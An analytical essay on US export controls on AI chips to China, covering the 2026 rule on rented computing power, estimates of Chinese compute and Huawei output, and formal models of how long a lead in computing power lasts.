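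The administration resisted stricter limits until a scandal at Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. US intelligence officials suspected her of working for China. NPR has not verified the claims, Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Within days, BIS released the rule that restricted rented computing power and removed the control on model weights. BIS said it wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided.

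Under the new requirement, a chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the United States gives, or will give, companies from China and other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The other listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

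| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier for valuing stolen weights, 758 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. They would need two and a half years to train Kimi K3, which Cunningham estimates took roughly 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The threshold is therefore enough for experiments and for serving customers on a modest scale, but not for training a frontier model.

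BIS counts linked data centres together if they work as a single pool, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. It could use them to run small experiments or serve customers, since separate copies of a model do not need to exchange data, but they would be poorly suited to training a large model.

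BIS also announced a second test, which it says has applied since 2023. If a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, supplying chips to that data centre counts as supplying them on the Chinese company's behalf. BIS advised companies that had broken this rule to report themselves. National Law Review mocks BIS for announcing that a business many had thought legal had been illegal for three years.

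A data centre can pass one test and fail the other. One with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 of them to Chinese companies passes the 50 per cent test but exceeds the 12 million threshold. One with 700 H100s that rents them all to a single Chinese company is under the threshold but fails the 50 per cent test. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, Nvidia had told data centre operators earlier in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. The larger data centre would have met that condition.

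Suppliers must now obtain a data centre's own checks on who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Hiring a foreign intermediary does not avoid the rule because, as Holland & Knight points out, BIS also counts customers that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one.

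A data centre also needs a licence if it starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies after its chips are installed. National Law Review reports that data centres already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one, so much of the existing business can continue until mid-February 2027. BIS also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, so a Chinese shopping or video company can keep renting chips for that purpose if it does not generate new content.

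The rule as worded does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there never leave the country. It could also fail in court. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule, and the bill on remote access that the House passed in January, which BIS had supported, has not become law.

BIS added a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports shipments monthly. An American cloud company can therefore import chips for a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The American company must still get a licence if it rents more than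 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. According to Holland & Knight, chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, except in deals between approved companies.

A Chinese company could also have its own chip designs manufactured abroad. The rule makes that harder by requiring foreign factories to treat more designs as controlled unless BIS has approved the designer. This requirement also affects some designers with no connection to China, including Israeli ones.

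### How much computing power China has

Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same processing speed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, made the following estimates before the November rule, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

| Computing power available to China, in millions of H100-equivalents | 2026 | End of 2027 |
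|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| All other sources | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 |

If the new rule ended all foreign renting, China would have about a third less computing power at the end of 2027 than the institute forecast, but still more than it had in 2026. The actual loss should be smaller, because the rule permits renting below the threshold and BIS may grant licences. The estimate for renting is the least certain part of the table. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* noted in May 2026 that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

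Smuggling is even harder to measure. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026), The Information reported that Jensen Huang's ties to the former Megaspeed executive had led to at least $7.5 billion in chip sales to China. NewsBreak's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO Amid China Spy Scandal* puts the alleged number of restricted chips obtained through Megaspeed at 240,000. The two figures are consistent, at about $31,000 a chip, but neither has been proved. If each chip was about as fast as an H100, the 240,000 chips would amount to 5 per cent of China's total.

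The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. The gap in spending is smaller. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that Goldman Sachs expected five large American technology companies to invest $764 billion in 2026, mainly in AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for four Chinese ones. China gets less computing power for its money partly because it cannot freely buy the best chips.

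Huawei makes China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make about four times as many, and each Nvidia chip is much faster. Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Much of Huawei's production also depends on foreign memory.

| Huawei chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Source of memory |
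|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, but slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

A third of the chips in the table use foreign memory, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory in 2026. Huawei depended even more on foreign parts in 2025. Engineers who took apart the 910C, its best chip that year, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Production figures from that period therefore overstate how much China could make alone.

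Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, shows the same shortage. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. Epoch measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much power the site could use, and inferred that it holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Electricity does not limit the site. Nvidia's newest chips do about two and a half times as much work for the same power, so a Chinese data centre would have 40 per cent of the computing capacity of an American one with the same electricity supply.

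### What developers can do with Huawei's chips

A transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked in July 2026. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering customers' queries, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. For training, which needs more raw calculation and constant communication between chips, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips.

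Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Huawei chips could serve all of DeepSeek's current customers and do much of the later training, in which a model mostly generates answers for grading. Reuters reported that DeepSeek also used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but nobody outside the company knows whether that included the expensive first stage.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it used more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips to train LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Cunningham considers this plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days and 10^25 operations. LongCat performs well below the frontier, but it shows that the controls no longer prevent very large training runs in China. Cunningham estimates that a run on the scale of Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically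 finish it in around five.

This difference in speed affects research more than it affects any single model. A laboratory that can finish ten large experiments while its competitor finishes one can try many more ideas that might fail. LongCat and Kimi K3 reduce the disadvantage by using only a small part of the model for each token, but American developers can do the same, especially once a Chinese company has published its design.

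Chinese developers rarely say in public how short of chips they are. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, according to Epoch AI. An anonymous source was more direct, saying that new limits on rented chips could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But in August 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, as reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Both kinds of claim may be self-interested, since Huawei sells chips and a laboratory that has fallen behind has reason to blame a shortage.

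How companies use their chips is better evidence than what they say about them. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, is that the software for Chinese chips is unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. American critics have also accused Moonshot of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy calls the accusation entirely unfounded.

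### The dispute over the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power matters more as AI develops. They say a follower could once train a competitive model with a few thousand chips and clever engineering, but the leaders now spend so much that engineering cannot easily make up the difference. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the country with more chips would gain more by using AI throughout its economy, so the best model's score is the wrong thing to watch. The commentary expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but most later measurements contradict that forecast.

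If the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Three million H200s equal three million H100s in processing speed, more than three times Huawei's output for the year. But the January rule would make a sale of that size difficult, because Nvidia could not ship three million to China until it had shipped six million to American customers. Nvidia sold only 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025.

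Critics reply that the controls create the Chinese competitors they are meant to hold back. In May 2025 Huang, then head of Nvidia, called them a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in about four years, and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers energy and government support, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. Money has since flowed into the industry. Shares in CXMT, China's largest memory maker, rose almost 500 per cent on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply contract with the company.

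The controls probably explain part of this growth, because they guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. But China's effort to make its own chips began years before the AI boom, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes, and Beijing would have had strategic reasons to continue it anyway. The controls also deprive Chinese chipmakers of the foreign memory and manufacturing machines they need most. So far, these shortages seem to have hurt Chinese chipmakers more than the extra demand has helped them, since Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers.

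The H20 ban caused the best-documented cost to an American company. Geopolitechs reports that Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and that it sold none in China. At that rate, Nvidia would lose $16 billion a year, close to Dagens Næringsliv's $17 billion valuation of its Chinese market. Nvidia recovered a little by selling $650 million worth of H20s outside China.

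Critics of the controls say chip sales to China pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead. This argument is weaker for Nvidia than for a company with less demand for its products. Even in the quarter of the H20 loss, Nvidia's revenue from data centre chips was $33.8 billion, 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. If Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers can make, it can sell the chips barred from China to other customers and lose little. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China and already had it in stock. Nvidia would lose more if demand elsewhere fell, or if Huawei used its protected home market to become a serious competitor abroad.

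Critics have a stronger case when they say the controls leak. By the estimates above, China rents more foreign computing power than Huawei produces in a year, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Renting is in some ways worse for American policy than smuggling, because the customer can get the newest chips with official support. But rented chips also stay within reach of American orders. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer checks, Washington cannot know what Chinese companies use the chips for. A well-enforced licence system for renting might therefore serve Washington better than a ban that drives the same customers to smugglers.

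### How the protection changes with time

A chip that China already has keeps working under an embargo, but it loses value as better ones appear. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 3.4 times the speed of the H100, which began shipping about three years earlier. If, purely for illustration, a fifth of China's chips wore out or stopped being worth their electricity each year, China would have to add about 720,000 H100-equivalents a year to keep its total computing power constant, excluding rented chips.

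Huawei's total output in 2026 would cover that. Its 990,000 chips with Chinese memory would fall slightly short on their own, since each is only about half as fast as an H100, but other Chinese chipmakers could supply some of the difference. So even if smuggling and renting stopped completely, China's stock of computing power would probably stay roughly level. China would fall behind because American companies are adding computing power so quickly.

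How long this lasts depends on the slowest part of China's supply chain, which is currently memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. From then on, Huawei's main problem will be the speed of each chip. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Controls on those machines will then matter more than controls on memory.

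Epoch does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia this decade. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as China produces for it, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to get around its manufacturing limits by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip made that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips. Forecasts for later years are much less certain because they depend on whether China learns to build chipmaking machines itself.

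The US government could also end the advantage sooner by allowing more chip sales to China. Chinese companies could use the chips from three months of large sales for years, even if a new ban followed. By comparison, a three-month ban like the one on the H20 blocks about three months of deliveries.

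## How long an advantage in computing power lasts: the formal models

A country with 16 times as much computing power as its rival is ahead, but calculating its lead in months also requires knowing how capability increases with computing power and how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls.

### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders alike

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the fall in training costs. Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years and better methods halved the number of operations needed about every nine months.

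Their model has two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys *h*(*i*) operations, and the training method *f* turns those operations into a model with performance

*p* = *f*(*h*(*i*)).

As chips and methods improve, both functions rise, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, so the developer who spends the most can build a model that outperforms all earlier ones.

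Pilz and colleagues imagine a leading laboratory, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the laboratory reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By then the laboratory has long since moved on to other capabilities. A government that wants to keep one dangerous capability from criminals is therefore working against the access effect, which continues until almost anyone can afford that capability. A company that only wants to sell the best model benefits from the performance effect and may stay ahead indefinitely.

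In practice, training budgets have grown. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, so the largest developers have increased their lead by more than efficiency alone would allow. They have also stopped sharing their methods. OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and training algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this information for GPT-4.

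A leader's advantage shrinks as performance approaches the highest level that is useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a noticeably better digit reader, and followers have caught up. A tiny advantage can still be worth a lot when the goal is to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. A leader can also keep customers after losing its technical lead if its model is built into other products they use.

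### From a ratio of chips to a number of months

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves without numbers, so their model does not give a lag in months. A simple formula does, assuming both sides grow at the same steady rate. The formula uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods.

Suppose the follower has effective compute *F* today, the leader has *R* times as much, and both amounts grow by a factor *g* each year. A capability that requires effective compute *E* comes within the leader's reach at time *t*₁ and the follower's at time *t*₂, where

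*R* × *F* × *g*^*t*₁ = *E* and *F* × *g*^*t*₂ = *E*.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *g*^(*t*₂ − *t*₁) = *R*, so

lag in years = ln *R* / ln *g*.

If *R* = 10 and *g* = 12, values chosen only for illustration, the lag is about 11 months. Each doubling of *R* adds about 3.3 months. An export control that halves the follower's computing power therefore lengthens the lag by about three months, whether the leader began with twice as much computing power or 50 times as much.

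*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the actual growth rates. Each year, chips deliver about 1.36 times as much computing per dollar, methods become 2.8 times as efficient, and the leading developers spend three times as much on training. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.4 a year. The table also shows the lag if both sides stopped increasing their spending, which would reduce *g* to 3.8.

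| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if spending keeps growing (*g* = 11.4) | Lag if spending stops growing (*g* = 3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.4 months | 6.2 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 21 months |
| 16 times | 14 months | 25 months |
| 32 times | 17 months | 31 months |

Anthropic had roughly ten times the computing power of MiniMax and Z.ai combined in 2025, and the Institute for Progress estimates the United States' advantage over China at sixteenfold. The same advantage gives a shorter lead when the whole field is moving fast. If spending on AI stalled everywhere, followers would have to wait for cheaper chips and better methods, and their lag would almost double.

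The formula also implies that the November 2026 rule on rented chips would add roughly two months to the American lead if it left China with a third less computing power at the end of 2027 than it would otherwise have had.

Secrecy about methods adds less than one might expect. If followers learn of every new method *d* months late, the lag grows by

*d* × ln 2.8 / ln 11.4 = 0.42 × *d*.

By hiding every new method for four months, the leader would extend its lead by only 1.7 months, because the follower would still benefit from its growing stock of chips. The leader would have to hide every new method for eight months to gain as much as it would by halving the follower's computing power.

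### How much copying has to explain

Most measured lags are between three and eight months, well below the 11 to 14 months that the formula gives for present advantages, so something must be making up for part of the followers' shortage of chips. Comparing the leader's actual advantage with 11.4^(*m*/12), the advantage that the formula implies for a lag of *m* months, shows how much.

| Measured lag | Advantage that would produce it | Multiplier the follower needs if the real advantage is 10 times | If it is 16 times |
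|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3 times | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 6 months | 3.4 times | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 8 months | 5.1 times | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 months | 7.6 times | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The severalfold savings that Epoch AI attributes to distillation could account for most of these multipliers, but there are other explanations. A leader with hundreds of millions of users has to use much of its computing power to serve them, so its advantage in training may be smaller than its advantage in chips. Measured lags also understate the real ones if leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. And if open models trail by eight to ten months, as private tests suggest, there is little left to explain by copying.

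DeepSeek's R1 allows a more direct check. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses, on little evidence, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. R1 appeared 4.3 months after o1-preview, and general progress in methods over that time would have reduced the computation required by a factor of only about 1.4. That leaves a factor of about seven unexplained. DeepSeek may have gained it from its own engineering, from what OpenAI's announcement revealed or from the answers of OpenAI's models, or the guess about o1 may be too high.

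The formula also assumes that the ratio *R* stays constant. If a follower cannot increase its spending, its effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year while the leader's grows 11.4-fold. The follower needs about 1.8 years to repeat each year of the leader's progress, so each of those years adds almost ten months to its lag.

### Scores with a ceiling and scores without one

Even when the lag grows without limit, the difference in what the two models can do may shrink to zero. Fogelson and colleagues work out when this happens by comparing a leader that keeps raising its budget with a developer whose budget stays fixed. They call the second developer's models "meek", after the biblical promise that the meek shall inherit the earth.

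Let *P*(*C*) be a measure of performance that changes smoothly with effective compute *C* and never falls as *C* rises. The leader's compute grows by a factor *b* each year and the other developer's by a smaller factor *a*, which is still above 1 because chips and methods improve for everyone. The measure is meek if, for every such pair and every starting amount *C*₀,

*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

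If the gap does not vanish, they call the measure "mighty".

They prove that every measure with a ceiling is meek. That is, if *P*(*C*) ≤ *M* for all *C*, the difference above tends to zero, because both scores keep rising towards the same upper limit and the leader only gets close to it sooner. The percentage of one-hour programming tasks that a model completes is a measure of this kind, because it cannot exceed 100%.

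The theorem about unbounded measures is less obvious. A measure without a ceiling is meek if and only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

*P*(*C*) / log log *C* → 0 as *C* → ∞.

The theorem requires that, when the measure is plotted against log log *C*, its growth eventually either keeps speeding up or keeps slowing down. The double logarithm is the dividing line because one logarithm turns *b*^*t* × *C*₀ into *t* log *b* + log *C*₀. Over time, the ratio of the two developers' logarithms approaches log *b* / log *a*, and a second logarithm turns this nearly constant ratio into a nearly constant difference.

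Log log *C* grows very slowly, increasing by only 0.69 when *C* rises from 10^12 to 10^24. Most unbounded measures that people use grow faster and are therefore mighty, including the length of the tasks a model completes half the time.

Both examples can describe the same two models. Fogelson and colleagues let the leader's task length double every seven months, as METR had measured, and start both developers level at GPT-4's release in March 2023. Their assumptions give these figures:

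| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's task length | Fixed-budget developer's task length | Leader's advantage on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 22 percentage points |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 33 points |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 7 points |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | 1 point |

After 12 years, the fixed-budget developer is more than five years behind the leaders and can handle tasks only about one six-hundredth as long as theirs. Someone who needs only one-hour tasks would hardly notice the difference. These figures are stylised, and Mozilla more recently estimated that the leaders' task length doubles even faster. The leaders' advantage on one-hour tasks also grows for years before it shrinks, so a widening gap on a benchmark does not prove that the gap will last.

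Which measure to use depends on what people want from the model. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so improvements eventually stop mattering to that engineer. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and will always prefer the leader's model. In chess, an engine running on any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a larger computing budget adds nothing against human players, but a stronger engine still beats a weaker one.

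Even a success rate, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, can be measured on a scale with no upper limit by counting its nines (two for 99 per cent, three for 99.9 per cent). Under one published scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A developer with a small budget will eventually reach 99 per cent, but customers who value each additional nine as much as the last will keep paying the leader.

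This means that export controls on chips can only delay a rival on bounded measures, provided the rival's chips and methods keep improving at all. For example, a criminal who needs a model that can reliably reproduce a known software vulnerability can use any model above that threshold. On unbounded measures, such as how many targets an attacker can handle at once, limits on chips can preserve a gap permanently. Secrecy does not preserve a lead on a bounded measure either, unless it stops all shared progress.

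Both theorems describe the distant future, but a government may care only about the next three years. The comparison also assumes that the leader can keep multiplying its spending, which requires revenue to grow fast enough to pay for it. If a chatbot that is good enough for most customers becomes nearly free, the leader may no longer be able to afford the growth that keeps it ahead.

### Methods that work best with many chips

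In the lag formula, a better method is equally valuable to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important new methods were worth much more to developers with a lot of computing power. They define the gain from a new method as *f*(*C*), which can vary with the number of training operations, *C*. The new method needs *C* / *f*(*C*) operations to produce a model as good as the old method produces with *C*.

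They tried to explain the estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which corresponds to the 2.8-fold yearly rate used above. They trained small models and removed one known improvement at a time. Most improvements raised efficiency less than twofold, and all those they tested raised it less than tenfold together. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

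They then trained models of several sizes with two designs, the transformer and the LSTM, which was common before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one that required larger models. Extending the trend to the typical training budgets of 2023, they estimate that switching to an early form of the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla scaling laws cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and the two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run of 10^16 operations, the whole decade of progress might have cut the computing power needed by a factor of only 20.

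Between those two training budgets, the gain rises on average about 2.3-fold for every tenfold increase in computing power. So a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would get a little less than half the benefit from learning the same methods. Half of 3,360 is still a very large improvement, so the result only weakens the case for guarding such methods.

The finding also affects the lag formula. If training became more efficient partly because training runs grew, a follower does not get the full 2.8-fold improvement just by waiting. In the extreme case where waiting brings no better methods, *g* falls from 11.4 to 4.1, the yearly growth in computing power alone, and a tenfold advantage lasts almost 20 months. Measured lags are much shorter. To explain a six-month lag, copying and clever engineering would have to multiply the follower's computing power by five, rather than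 the three in the earlier table.

A lack of chips can also keep a developer from discovering good methods. A method whose gain grows with scale may look mediocre in a small experiment, and a laboratory without enough chips to run a large one may discard it. Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of computing power, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But a laboratory with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails, while the leaders may stick to methods they trust.

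These findings rest on a long extrapolation, from scaling experiments with models of at most 29 million parameters to runs of about 10^22 operations in 2023. The two big gains also came from ideas that every serious developer now uses. But the later refinements to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every size, so a leaked trick of that sort would be as useful to a small laboratory as to a large one. The study ends in 2023 and does not cover reinforcement learning for reasoning, the method behind o1.

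### Can a short lead become permanent?

So far the leader's better model has not helped it make the next one, but it might if AI does much of the research. This possibility, which Pilz and colleagues mentioned in a footnote in 2023, is the strongest reason to think that a lead of a few months could matter for decades.

The lag formula can be extended to the case where AI multiplies the speed of research on methods by *m*. Methods then improve by a factor of 2.8^*m* a year, while computing power still grows 4.1-fold.

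| Research speed, leader and follower | What happens to a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|
| Normal for both | Steady lag of 11 months |
| Doubled for both | Steady lag of 8 months |
| Doubled for the leader, 1.5 times for the follower | Lag grows by about 2 months a year |
| Doubled for the leader, normal for the follower | Lag grows by about 5 months a year |

Faster research therefore shortens the lead if both sides benefit equally. The lead grows only if the leader's AI is better at research than the follower's, and becomes self-reinforcing only if that difference keeps increasing as the lead grows.

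*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report published in February, examines such feedback in a whole economy. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead in income keeps widening by itself, so that the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The model describes two countries or blocs after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do any work a person can, and assumes that the AI works reliably and stays under control.

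The model follows four gaps between leader and follower, all in logarithms: the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely they use it (*z*), their hardware (*h*) and their income (*y*). After any initial head start has ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z*
change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*
change in *h* = μ*y* + λ₃*h*.

A negative λ means the follower closes the gap by imitation and investment. A positive λ₁ means better AI speeds up its own improvement. The other parameters link the gaps, because a country learns from using AI (β), uses AI more when the AI is better (ρ) and spends part of its extra income on hardware (μ).

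With plentiful hardware, an early lead fades away only if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ.

If λ₁ is positive, the lead always grows in this model, because Sytsma takes λ₂ to be negative, which makes the product on the left, λ₁λ₂, negative. But a lead can also grow when AI does nothing to improve itself. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so that each gap alone would close by almost a fifth every year. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, because wide use improves the AI faster than the follower can imitate it.

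A hardware shortage slows this process, because a country cannot use more AI than its chips can run. But the shortage can also protect the leader from a poorer follower, because the leader can spend its higher income on more chips, which lets it use and learn from more AI. The lead then grows if β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ).

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of the model, each covering 20 years, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and random values for the other quantities. The lead faded in only 20 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on the head start and on how quickly investors responded. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. A longer head start made gaps that large more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded, because that depends on the feedback.

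Self-improving AI was present in 96 per cent of the 2,024 extreme runs and took about ten years on average to produce the hundredfold gap. Of the remaining runs, reinvestment in hardware drove 80 and learning from use drove two.

The report also tests what a follower could do once the leader's income is five times its own. One option is to restrict the leader's access to chips, supply chains and other inputs. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the extreme runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of those with it. Even the toughest restrictions prevented the gap in only 12 per cent of the extreme runs with self-improving AI. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets worked much less well. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully.

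These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the draws were positive, and every one of those guaranteed a growing lead before the simulation began. A narrower range would have given a very different result. The upper limit comes from the formula

λ₁ = 1.4 × *s* × θ × (*m* − 1),

where 1.4 is the present yearly rate of software progress in logarithms, *s* is the part of that progress that matters for the quality of AI, and θ is the part of the leader's speed-up that followers fail to copy. Sytsma sets *m* to four, *s* to a half and θ to a quarter, which gives about 0.5 and a quality gap that doubles every 17 months. If followers failed to copy only a twentieth, λ₁ would be 0.1 and the gap would take seven years to double. Nobody has measured θ for AI that does its own research.

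The model also keeps each λ constant however large the gap becomes. Sytsma acknowledges that the income gap could level off at a very large but finite size if followers caught up faster when they had more to copy. Despite these objections, the condition still shows that a permanent lead requires strong feedback but not an especially long head start.

### The case that leads keep eroding

Abiri (2025), a law professor, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads do not last. The paper disputes the belief that countries should drop safety rules to win an AI race, which makes sense only if moving faster for a while can produce a lasting advantage. Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in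 February 2025. During 2024 the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a mathematics test. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing power at the time, and attracted $109 billion of private investment in AI in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion.

The figures for MMLU and MATH are weaker evidence than they look. Both tests have a maximum score, so by the theorem on bounded measures, the gap would eventually close even if the leader's advantage in computing power grew every year. Chatbot Arena votes are less affected by this problem, though people may not notice which model is better when both answer an easy question well. The period also ends in early 2025, around when the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest.

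Abiri's reasons for the erosion are more durable than the scores. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, developers released about two thirds of 2023's foundation models openly, and researchers often change jobs and take their experience with them. In Sytsma's model, open release and researchers changing jobs make λ₁ more negative. Falling prices less clearly help followers, because they also let the leader do more with its larger budget.

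The two arguments are partly about different things. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a Substack article on the RAND report of the same name, grants that R1 appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, but distinguishes equal capability from equal economic results. If two countries had equally good models, the one with more chips could still earn more. The two arguments do conflict over future models that could do research, but Abiri's figures predate such models.

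### What evidence on AI research would settle it

In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the leaders' gains from using AI in their own research were perhaps "noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Models have improved a great deal since then, but even a large speed-up in research would not show that a lead can sustain itself, because followers use AI for research too.

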